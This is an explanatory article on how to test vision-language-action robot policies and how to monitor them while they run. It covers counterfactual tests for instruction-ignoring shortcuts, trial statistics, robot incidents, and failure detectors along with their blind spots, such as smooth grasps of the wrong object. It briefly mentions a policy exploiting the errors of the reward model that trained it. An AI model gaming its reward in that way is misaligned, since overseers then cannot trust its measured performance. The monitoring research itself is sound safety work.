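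A direct experiment seems feasible. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a vision-language model on the same questions, one with harmful answers and one with harmless ones, and give both the same robot training. They would then test both on ordinary requests that are equally easy to fulfil safely or dangerously, such as handing someone a knife handle first or blade first. They would also have to measure general skill, since a robot that had only become clumsier might present the blade by accident.

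## How can unwanted behaviour be found before deployment?

A tester can check whether a robot is following instructions or relying on a shortcut by running the policy twice from the same starting state, with the same random seed, and changing one thing between the runs. Any difference in behaviour then comes from that change.

### Changing one thing at a time

| Change | What the robot should do | What other outcomes suggest |
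|---|---|---|
| The instruction names another object in the scene | Handle that object | Taking the usual object suggests a scene shortcut. Going to the named object's training place suggests an instruction shortcut. |
| The target swaps places with another object | Go to the target's new place | Closing at the old place fits either shortcut. Fumbling at the new place suggests clumsiness. |
| The instruction is blank | Hold still | If it completes a task, the scene alone is enough to start it. |
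| The named object is absent | Hold still or ask | If it takes something else, it acts without a working check that the request is possible. |
| A paraphrase replaces the instruction | Do the same task | Failure suggests dependence on particular words. Success means little if a blank instruction works too. |
| The object is heavier | Do the same task, lifting more carefully | An identical lift suggests a learned movement that ignores weight. |

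For the first change, the usual object should not be where the named object was during training, because otherwise both shortcuts lead to the same grasp. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus already include several of these changes, and ConflictVLA-Bench adds false premises.

In a simulator, it makes sense to start by running the same test twice with nothing changed. If the two runs end differently, the tester isn't controlling everything that affects the outcome. Each comparison also needs many random seeds, because the GR00T checkpoints often behaved differently when only the noise changed.

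The same design can also test reward models. Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts after changing only the instruction. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", RoboReward-8B scored attempts that opened the middle drawer slightly higher than those that opened the top one (4.91 versus 4.83 out of 5).

### Scoring every outcome

A success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that froze from one that did another task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore scored every episode on both the requested task and the scene's usual task. They wrote 50 new instructions for LIBERO scenes and recorded, for each task, whether the gripper touched the task's object and whether the robot completed the task. The table gives averages in percent.

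| Model | Touched named object | Completed requested task | Touched usual object | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

A robot can touch both the named object and the usual one in the same episode. In the suite that targets former background objects, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of episodes and the usual one in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so it touched both in at least 8% of episodes. A tester should also record the order of contacts.

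Scoring both tasks also shows whether a remedy gets the robot to do the requested task or only stops it from doing the usual one. The same researchers developed CAG, the method that amplifies the instruction's effect. Its training-free version reduced π0.5's completions of the usual task from 60.9% to 43.5%, but completions of the requested task rose only from 13.2% to 16.8%, so most of the prevented mistakes became other failures.

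Two scores are still too few for a kitchen where ten tasks are possible. A tester should check whether the robot did any of the ten, as Jang and colleagues did, and should record as separate outcomes whether it held still and whether it damaged anything along the way.

### Splitting success into parts

Even a complete list of final outcomes doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (February 2026) measured choosing an object separately from grasping it. They put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker on a simulated table and told the arm to grasp one of them. They recorded "success" if the arm held the named object at the end, "grasped anything" if it held any object at any point, and "reached" if the gripper ended within 5 cm of the named object.

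They trained SmolVLA separately for each way of placing the objects. In the first three rows below, each object stays in its own region of the table, and the regions get larger from one row to the next. In the last two rows, every object appears in three of five small regions during training, and the test uses either those three or the other two. Each row covers 100 episodes.

| Placement | Success (%) | Grasped anything (%) | Reached (%) |
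|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| 8 × 12 cm regions | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| 12 × 16 cm regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Familiar object and region | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar combination | 0 | 31 | 2 |

With medium and large regions, the gripper nearly always ended beside the right object, so most failures were failures to grasp. The gripper wasn't simply going to the middle of the region, which in a 12 × 16 cm region would bring it within 5 cm of an evenly scattered object only about 41% of the time. With unfamiliar combinations of object and region, the arm almost never reached the named object, although every object and every region had appeared in training. SmolVLA could apparently find an object only in the places where that object had appeared during training.

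Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the robot can still grasp objects but fails to choose the right one. Their tests with unfamiliar combinations support this better than their tests with fully random placements. When a single object was placed anywhere, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of episodes, even though it had no choice to make. With five objects, more demonstrations didn't help (2% success with 10,000 and 1% with 100,000).

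Another way to divide an attempt is by time. Dong, Han and colleagues (June 2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages and measured how strongly the words affected each step. Their measure is

$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}}}$$

where $g_t^{\text{lang}}$ is how much the action at step $t$ responds to a tiny change in an average word token, and $g_t^{\text{vis}}$ is the same for image tokens. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Steps with a high ratio tended to be those where a translation changed the model's internal activations most.

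Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% in English to between 50.8% and 65.3% in the other languages. In French, it succeeded in 97.6% of LIBERO-Object episodes but only 15.2% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. It can do the LIBERO-Object tasks without any instruction, so the 97.6% success rate isn't evidence that it understands French.

The researchers also sampled 100 failures and noted the stage at which each became irrecoverable. In 53 cases this was the movement towards the target, and in 18 it was the grasp. Testers should therefore record where the arm first goes. However, the count is skewed towards early stages, because a robot that has already gone to the wrong place can't be counted as failing at a later stage.

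Pushing the activations at language-sensitive steps towards those from English demonstrations raised π0.5's success rate with Chinese instructions from 56.7% to 80.3%. Correcting the same number of random steps raised it to only 65.8%. Correcting every step gave 79.6%, so the benefit of selecting steps was mainly that fewer needed correcting.

A robot can also choose the right object but handle it wrongly. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, October 2026) tested for this by making containers heavier without changing their shape or starting position. In 13 tasks with closed containers, only the instruction indicated the change. For example, a "full carton of milk" weighed 308.9 g instead of 31.7 g. Two controls kept the original weight and used "carton of milk" or "empty carton of milk" in the instruction. In ten other tasks, coffee or soup was visible in an open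 container and the instruction stayed the same. Six VLA models attempted each task 20 times per condition.

SmolVLA's success fell from 71% to 12% with the full containers, mostly because of the wording rather than the weight. The controls reduced success nearly as much, and the extra weight lowered no model's success by more than 8 percentage points compared with "empty". Without the controls, a tester would have attributed the drop to the weight.

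Xu then compared the ten commands that follow each grasp. If $d_{OX}$ is the average difference between commands in the original and changed conditions, and $d_{OO}$ and $d_{XX}$ are the average differences between runs within each condition, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{d_{OX}}{\tfrac12\,(d_{OO}+d_{XX})}$$

An $R$ near 1 means the change affected the movement no more than a repeat run would. If runs differ by 0.20 within each condition and 0.28 between conditions, $R$ is 1.4. Most values were close to 1. For upward movement, SmolVLA scored between 1.35 and 1.40 in all three reworded conditions, and it lifted more slowly even when the instruction called the container empty. π0-FAST scored 1.33 when the contents were visible, but it lifted faster, whereas people lift heavy objects more slowly. No condition showed the contents without adding their weight, so the drop in success when they were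 visible (from 93% to 74% for π0-FAST) could come from either the sight of the contents or their weight.

### How many trials are enough?

Twenty trials can reveal a common fault but say little about a rare one. Suppose a policy misbehaves with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

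$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A household robot that handles 50 requests a day would do something unwanted about five times a week if it did so on 1.5% of requests, and about once every three weeks if it did so on 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials if none produces unwanted behaviour, or about 4,700 if one does.

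Robotics papers rarely report anywhere near that many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Among the 39 papers that stated how many real trials they ran per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. Automation can make larger numbers practical. One station of a system called AutoEval runs about 850 drawer trials a day with three human interventions, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field.

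The trials also have to be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, runs jobs one after another without resetting the scene, so one mistake can affect every later job. Counting each job as a separate trial would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Comparing policies on the same starting states

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a policy is worse than the old one. If they test both versions from the same starting states, neither version gets an easier set. Only the states where the outcomes differ give evidence about which version is worse, and McNemar's test uses just these states.

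Suppose both versions take the wrong object in 20 of 200 states, only the new one does in 15, and only the old one does in 3. If the versions were equally prone to the fault, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed in each of the 18 states where they differ. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would then arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. An analysis that treated the results as two separate samples would compare only the totals, 35 failures and 23, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

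On real robots, the order of the trials matters as well. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on data collection for robot learning, cites a policy that fell from 13 successes in 20 trials to 0 in 8 after an unrelated change to the laboratory, even though the starting conditions were the same. The researchers therefore alternate the policies within one session and keep hidden which policy is used in each trial until the end.

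Stopping the trials as soon as the result looks good would invalidate these calculations. Sequential tests allow early stopping, and *Physical AI* reports that one of them needed up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures of partial progress.

### Trials that resemble deployment

The bound of 3 in $n$ applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If a share $w_i$ of requests is of type $i$ and the robot misbehaves in a fraction $p_i$ of them, the overall rate is

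$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Suppose 5% of the requests in a home conflict with what the robot learned to do in that scene, and it gets 60% of these wrong but only 0.2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 3.2%, but it would be 0.2% in a test with no conflicting requests and 60% in a test with only conflicting ones. Developers need both kinds of test and an estimate of how often conflicts will occur.

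*ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for failures automatically, concentrating its trials near the conditions where a policy succeeds half the time. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the share of trials that fail isn't the failure rate a customer would see.

Simulated results don't transfer reliably to real robots either. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. *Physical AI* describes a better match, with a correlation of 0.924 between simulated and real success across six policy checkpoints tested on a Google robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining many simulated trials with a few real ones to estimate real performance. The real trials still have to include the situations that matter.

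### What a fixed test can miss

Most published tests of these behaviours use SmolVLA, OpenVLA-OFT or the π models in simulation. Larger commercial models may do better or fail in other ways.

Publishing a test also makes it less informative over time. If developers add Fang and colleagues' 50 new instructions to their training data, the score will rise even if the robot still ignores instructions outside that set. To prevent this, testers can keep some scenes private or generate new combinations of objects and places. *Physical AI* warns against evaluating a policy with the reward model that trained it, because the policy may have learned to exploit that model's errors.

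Behaviours that nobody thought to list are the hardest to find. ROBOGATE requires a policy to meet limits on grasp success, speed, collisions, drops and missed grasps, but none of these limits specifically covers picking up the wrong object. Checking a reward before training has the same weakness, since someone has to decide which failures to label. A partial remedy is to log every object that moves and have people watch a random sample of episodes, including successful ones, without a checklist.

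### Incidents outside the laboratory

Accidents could reveal behaviours missing from the lists, but public reports rarely identify what controlled the robot. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that a humanoid robot hit and injured an elderly spectator at a demonstration in Chengdu. It is not known why the robot hit the spectator or whether a VLA model was controlling it. In August, humanoids crashed into barriers and thrashed about during preparations for events in Beijing. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) attributes this only to "technical failures".

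The case most clearly linked to VLA models is a lawsuit against Figure, whose humanoids run the VLA model Helix. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in November 2025 after Figure dismissed him. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports his claim that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, the suit also alleges that one robot cut a gash in a stainless steel door. Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The claims concern the robots' strength, and it isn't known whether Helix caused the damage to the door.

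To find out whether a VLA model caused an accident, investigators would need the instruction, the camera images, the joint readings and the commands sent to the motors. With these and a copy of the model, they could rerun it on the same inputs, then change the instruction and see whether the commands changed.

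## How can unwanted behaviour be caught while the robot runs?

No set of tests covers every kitchen, so some failures will first appear while the robot is working. A run-time monitor scores each attempt as it unfolds and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot can then pause, try something else or call a person. Jang and colleagues' gate for missing instructions is a simple monitor that works only at the start of an episode. Most others keep watching until the end, using one or more of these signals:

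| Signal | What raises the score | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | They resemble those from past failures, or differ from those on the training data | A small network or a distance calculation |
| Successive action chunks | The new chunk contradicts the unused part of the last one | Almost none |
| Small perturbations | Slightly altered copies of the model propose different movements | Several extra runs of the model |
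| The scene | A separate vision-language model sees no progress on the task | Running a second large model |

### SAFE

A detector trained for a single task is of little use for a VLA model, which may get requests nobody has tested. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (June 2025) investigated whether failures on different tasks produce similar activations inside the model. They made a two-dimensional plot of π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO's ten long tasks. Activations from failing attempts clustered in one region, regardless of task. In one attempt, the activations stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot.

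SAFE adds a network of one or two layers that reads the VLA model's last-layer activations. It learns from rollouts that people have labelled as successes or failures, and nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. In the simpler version, the failure score at step $t$ is

$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_k)\big)$$

where $e_k$ stands for the activations at step $k$, $g$ is the small network, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. If the steps contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and then 0.8 and 0.9 after the robot drops something, the score goes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.1, 2.0. A second version uses an LSTM, a small network with a memory, and its score can also fall.

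The researchers tested the SAFE detector on tasks used in its training and on tasks kept out of it. They used AUROC to measure how reliably it scored failed rollouts higher than successful ones. Averaged over four simulated settings, the simpler version of SAFE reached 0.814 on seen tasks and 0.780 on unseen ones. The best alternative on unseen tasks, which compared activations with stored examples, reached 0.813 on seen tasks and 0.739 on unseen ones. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. On a real arm, it raised alarms after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

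"Unseen" here means unseen by the detector. The VLA models tested on LIBERO had been fine-tuned on that benchmark, including the tasks the detector had not seen. A request that is also new to the VLA model is a harder case.

### Choosing the threshold

A score is only useful with a threshold, and conformal calibration is a way to choose one from successful rollouts alone. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use its simplest form. They record the highest score in each of $n$ successful rollouts, sort these maximums from lowest to highest, and use number $k$ as the threshold:

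$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 rollouts and a 5% target, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th-smallest maximum. If the robot completes another successful rollout, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 maximums. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%.

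A 5% target needs at least 19 rollouts, because $k$ would be larger than $n$ with fewer. Lee and Har had 20 on their real arm, so their threshold was the highest score in the set. SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the rollout.

The argument about ranks assumes that the new rollout is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it comes from the same mix of tasks and conditions. If someone moves the camera or asks for a new kind of task, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. It also doesn't cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

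### Changed conditions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the old rollouts resemble the new ones. They reran the policies with distracting objects in the scene or with reworded instructions, and added these rollouts to SAFE's training and calibration data. They then tested both monitors under changed conditions, which on the real arm included new objects, clutter and different lighting.

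The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds.

| Policy | Always predicting failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

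SAFECAST beat SAFE every time, but with π0 on the real arm, both had lower F1 scores than a monitor that always predicts failure. Such a monitor would be useless, but it gets a high F1 score when most rollouts fail. The result still shows how much SAFE's performance can drop when conditions change. SAFECAST also depends on someone guessing which changes the robot will meet.

Treating everything unfamiliar as a failure doesn't work either. Zhu, Liu and Liu (*VLA-Scope*, 2026) ran OpenVLA through 1,400 simulated episodes, each with one of seven kinds of change. The robot failed in 77.5% of episodes with a changed camera but only 27.5% of those with a changed layout, so an alarm at every new layout would have been false 72.5% of the time.

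### Monitors that need no failures

Collecting failures is slow and can damage the robot. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, therefore combine two signals that don't require any. One is the distance between the model's current last-layer activations $f$ and those on its fine-tuning data:

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. For a single activation with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3 gives $d^2 = 4$. If the standard deviation were 2, the same value would give only 0.25.

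The other signal is the consistency of successive action chunks. A chunk contains more actions than the robot executes, so the leftover actions should match the beginning of the next chunk. Suppose the leftover actions would put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm, and the new chunk puts it at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The average difference is 1 cm. VLA-FAIL divides this by the range of the new movement, 2 cm, which gives 0.5. If the new movement covered 20 cm, the same difference would give only 0.05.

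An alarm sounds if either signal crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with two models, π0.5 and X-VLA. The consistency signal did well when the robot moved jerkily. The distance signal did better when the robot kept retrying the same action or made "default" movements that didn't fit the scene. Combining the signals was more dependable across tasks, but not always better than using one alone. On a kitchen task with π0.5, for example, consistency alone scored 0.99 out of 1, distance alone 0.62, and the combination 0.74. The combination adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds per action chunk.

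Lee and Har's monitor tests how firmly the training data determined a movement. It runs the original model alongside four copies, each with small random changes to the weights. Only the original controls the robot. All five get the same images, instruction and starting noise, and the monitor measures how much their proposed movements differ. With π0.5, its AUROC averaged 0.866 across 12 altered versions of LIBERO's suites, compared with 0.814 when the weights stayed fixed and only the noise varied.

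The method needs no training, but someone has to choose the strength of the changes. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm. On the real arm, the AUROC fell to 0.40 at a strength of 0.3. Lee and Har chose the strength using a set of rollouts that included failures, so the method still relied on some failure data.

### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE's training treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure, even the steps before anything went wrong. Instead, for *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) asked people to mark when the robot first clearly went off course. To limit the work, they first trained a detector on rough labels, which were computed from the robot's actions and flagged inconsistent, nearly motionless and wild movements. People then annotated only the 15% of rollouts from the training tasks about which the detector was least certain.

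On unseen tasks with π0, FailureSpot separated failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.766 for SAFE. With π0-FAST, the figures were 0.858 and 0.819. With OpenVLA, FailureSpot did slightly worse than SAFE (0.630 and 0.647), perhaps because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping chunks to compare.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector without these annotations. The detector is trained to give a failed rollout a higher peak score than a successful one. Within a failed rollout, it is also trained to give a higher average score after the sharpest rise than before it. It therefore has to find the suspicious moment itself. On some tests, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures and the share of successes it classifies correctly) was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best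 earlier trained detector.

Preventing a failure requires an alarm before it happens. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) present VLA-TuG, a detector that learns only from the steps before each failure. They argue that activations recorded after a drop teach a detector to recognise attempts that have already failed rather than ones about to fail. VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress.

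A failure counted as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure. The table shows the share of failures caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at the start of randomly chosen rollouts would score 20. LIBERO-X is a larger set of simulated tasks. The SAFE results are for the LSTM version.

| Setting | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen |
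|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.5 | 34.9 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T N1.7 | 74.1 | 51.2 | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 64.6 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.7 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 62.5 | 30.1 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 44.5 | 25.1 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

Both monitors score about a third to a half lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones. The loss was only a few points in SAFE's original tests, but those tests also counted alarms that came after the failure. On the real robot, neither monitor scored much above 20 on unseen tasks, and VLA-TuG was also poor at predicting the kind of failure. Its predictions were only 8% more accurate than always guessing the most common kind, compared with 171% more accurate on seen tasks.

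VLA-TuG's calibration is a clearer improvement. It searches for a threshold that limits false alarms and guarantees a minimum share of early detections. If the calibration data can't support both, it gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the targets. When it did give one, it met both targets in every run on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these runs, compared with at most 21% for the usual conformal methods.

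### Predicting what an action will lead to

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a movement before the robot makes it. One network learns to recognise trouble in the camera images. A second network takes the current image representation and the proposed action chunk, and predicts the representation after the movement. The part of the first network that scores images then scores this prediction. When the researchers replaced the proposed actions with actions from another rollout of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665, so it uses the proposed movement.

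Comparing ReAP with other monitors shows a trade-off between accuracy and speed. With OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.808, higher than ReAP's 0.770. But FIPER's alarms came on average 81% of the way through failed rollouts, compared with 33% for ReAP, counting missed failures as 100%. With π0, another monitor's alarms came at 16%, but its balanced accuracy was 0.531, barely better than guessing. On three real tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.90.

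### A smooth grasp of the wrong object

Suppose someone asks for the milk, and the arm fetches the ketchup that usually goes with the scene. The images and the word "milk" are both familiar. Successive chunks are consistent because the arm doesn't hesitate. Slightly altered copies of the model may also produce the same movement, since the training data always paired it with this scene. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures of this kind, such as "confidently stopping or ignoring a language instruction".

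A more basic limitation of ReAP is that neither of its networks receives the instruction. If the robot delivers ketchup, ReAP gives the same movements and images the same score whether someone asked for ketchup or milk. A monitor that compares only action chunks has the same limitation.

Lee and Har came close to testing this case when they evaluated π0.5 on LIBERO-Object after the objects had changed places. It succeeded in only 21% of episodes. Their perturbation method detected the failures with an AUROC of 0.640, and four other methods scored between 0.369 and 0.604. A value below 0.5 means that failed attempts tended to look more normal than successful ones. Lee and Har didn't sort the failures by kind, but in a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 usually reached for where the object used to be. Many of the undetected failures were therefore probably confident reaches to the wrong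 spot.

The perturbation method did better with moved objects in LIBERO-Spatial, where it reached 0.961. In one of these episodes, π0.5 picked up the right bowl but took it to where the plate had stood in training, and the method raised an alarm before the robot put the bowl down. Podolinsky and colleagues show another promising case, in which VLA-TuG raised an alarm before the robot put a bowl in the right-hand compartment of a drainer instead of the left-hand one. These two episodes are single examples, and it isn't clear why the perturbation method works so much better in this suite than in the other.

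Smooth movement can be a sign of failure. When Ma and colleagues trained a detector only on the rough labels from π0's actions, its AUROC for failing moments on unseen tasks was about 0.31, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. π0 often failed by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp with very consistent action chunks, which probably explains at least part of the result.

Most published averages give little information about how well monitors detect wrong-object failures. The failures Ma and colleagues describe are repeated grasps, standing still and swinging about, which are all visible in the robot's movement. If 20% of failures were smooth deliveries of the wrong object, and a monitor had an AUROC of 0.5 (no better than chance) on those and 0.9 on the rest, its overall AUROC would still be 0.82. Evaluations of monitors therefore need to score wrong-object failures separately, as the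 evaluation of the reward model Robometer does.

A monitor that compares the request with the object would be better suited to the problem. Linear probes can read the requested object from some models' activations, so a detector could in principle check it against the object the arm is approaching. An outside vision-language model also receives both the instruction and the images, and Seligmann and colleagues suggest combining one with VLA-FAIL. (Reading the robot's own written plan is less reliable, since the plan and the movement can differ.)

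Outside models can be slow and inaccurate. Park and colleagues' small detector was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model and ran over 2,000 times as fast. Robometer, which is built on a vision-language model, could hardly identify the drawer specified in the instruction. It might be enough to ask the vision-language model one narrow question just before the gripper closes, such as whether the object between the fingers is the milk. The robot can usually wait a second or two at that point.

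### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a robot fails in 10% of its attempts, and a monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts there are 100 failures, of which it catches 80, and 900 successes, of which it interrupts 45. So 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64%, are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attempts that fail, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

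$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

If the robot improves and fails in only 1% of attempts, just 14% of the same monitor's alarms are real. A better robot therefore needs a monitor with fewer false alarms, or people will start to ignore the alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to calculate a minimum share of real alarms, which was between 58% and 71% in their tests. A developer would have to recalculate that minimum for a robot that fails less often.

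Repeated checking also adds false alarms. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a single decision after 60 actions caught 70.7% of failures and gave false alarms in 12.5% of successes. When any alarm in the first 60 actions counted, the monitor caught 83.5% of failures, but false alarms rose to 50.7%. Calibrating the threshold on each rollout's highest score avoids this problem, because the threshold then allows for every check in the rollout.

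Whether the robot should stop at an alarm depends on how the loss from a needless stop compares with the loss a justified stop prevents. When 64% of alarms are real, there are about 1.8 real alarms for every false one, so stopping is worthwhile unless a needless stop loses more than 1.8 times what a justified one saves. When only 14% are real, stopping is worthwhile only if a needless stop loses less than about a sixth of what a justified one saves.

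### How early must an alarm come?

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. The monitor needs time to gather evidence and compute a score, and the arm needs time to stop.

Gathering evidence is usually the slowest part of detection. Zhu and colleagues' monitor had an AUROC of 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. Smoothing adds to the delay. VLA-FAIL keeps a running average of its consistency signal and gives each new value a weight of one tenth, so after a sudden jump the average takes seven updates to get halfway to the new level.

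Small detectors run quickly. VLA-TuG takes 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and the robot gets a new action chunk every 400 milliseconds, so the score is ready before the chunk begins and the robot could refuse to execute a suspicious one. ReAP adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 already takes. Methods that sample many possible actions took over 220 milliseconds in the same comparison. An arm moving at 25 cm per second covers 10 cm in 400 milliseconds and half a metre in two seconds, so a large model is too slow to check every movement of a fast arm.

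Average detection times can make a monitor seem quicker than it is, because failed attempts usually run until the time limit. The perturbation method's alarms came on average 56% of the way through the failed attempts it detected. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with a different policy, 70% of successful attempts had finished by 55% of the time limit. An alarm halfway through a failed attempt may therefore come after the robot has delivered the wrong object.

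### When stopping is unsafe

A robot that has only just begun to reach can usually stop without harm. Stopping may cause harm if the arm is holding a pan of hot oil, pouring from a kettle or pressing a door against someone's hand. A humanoid that freezes in the middle of a step may fall, and a gripper that loses power may drop what it holds. In these cases it may be safer to put the object down, back away or finish the movement slowly.

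The robot therefore needs a planned response for each stage of a task. Predicting the kind of failure could help to choose the response. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the riskiest of VLA-TuG's three most likely predictions. In their demonstrations, the robot paused, an outside program moved the gripper towards the correct target, and the policy then continued and succeeded. They showed only individual cases and didn't measure how often such corrections help.

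Pausing the robot may change very little, because a policy without memory will probably reach for the ketchup again when it resumes. A person or another system has to change the gripper's position, the instruction or the model's computation. Stopping can also leave the robot in a position that wasn't in its training demonstrations, where the policy may behave less predictably.

False alarms matter too, because a needless stop while pouring could cause a spill that the policy would have avoided. Developers need to trigger alarms deliberately at every stage of a task, including during attempts that are going well, and record what the robot does next.
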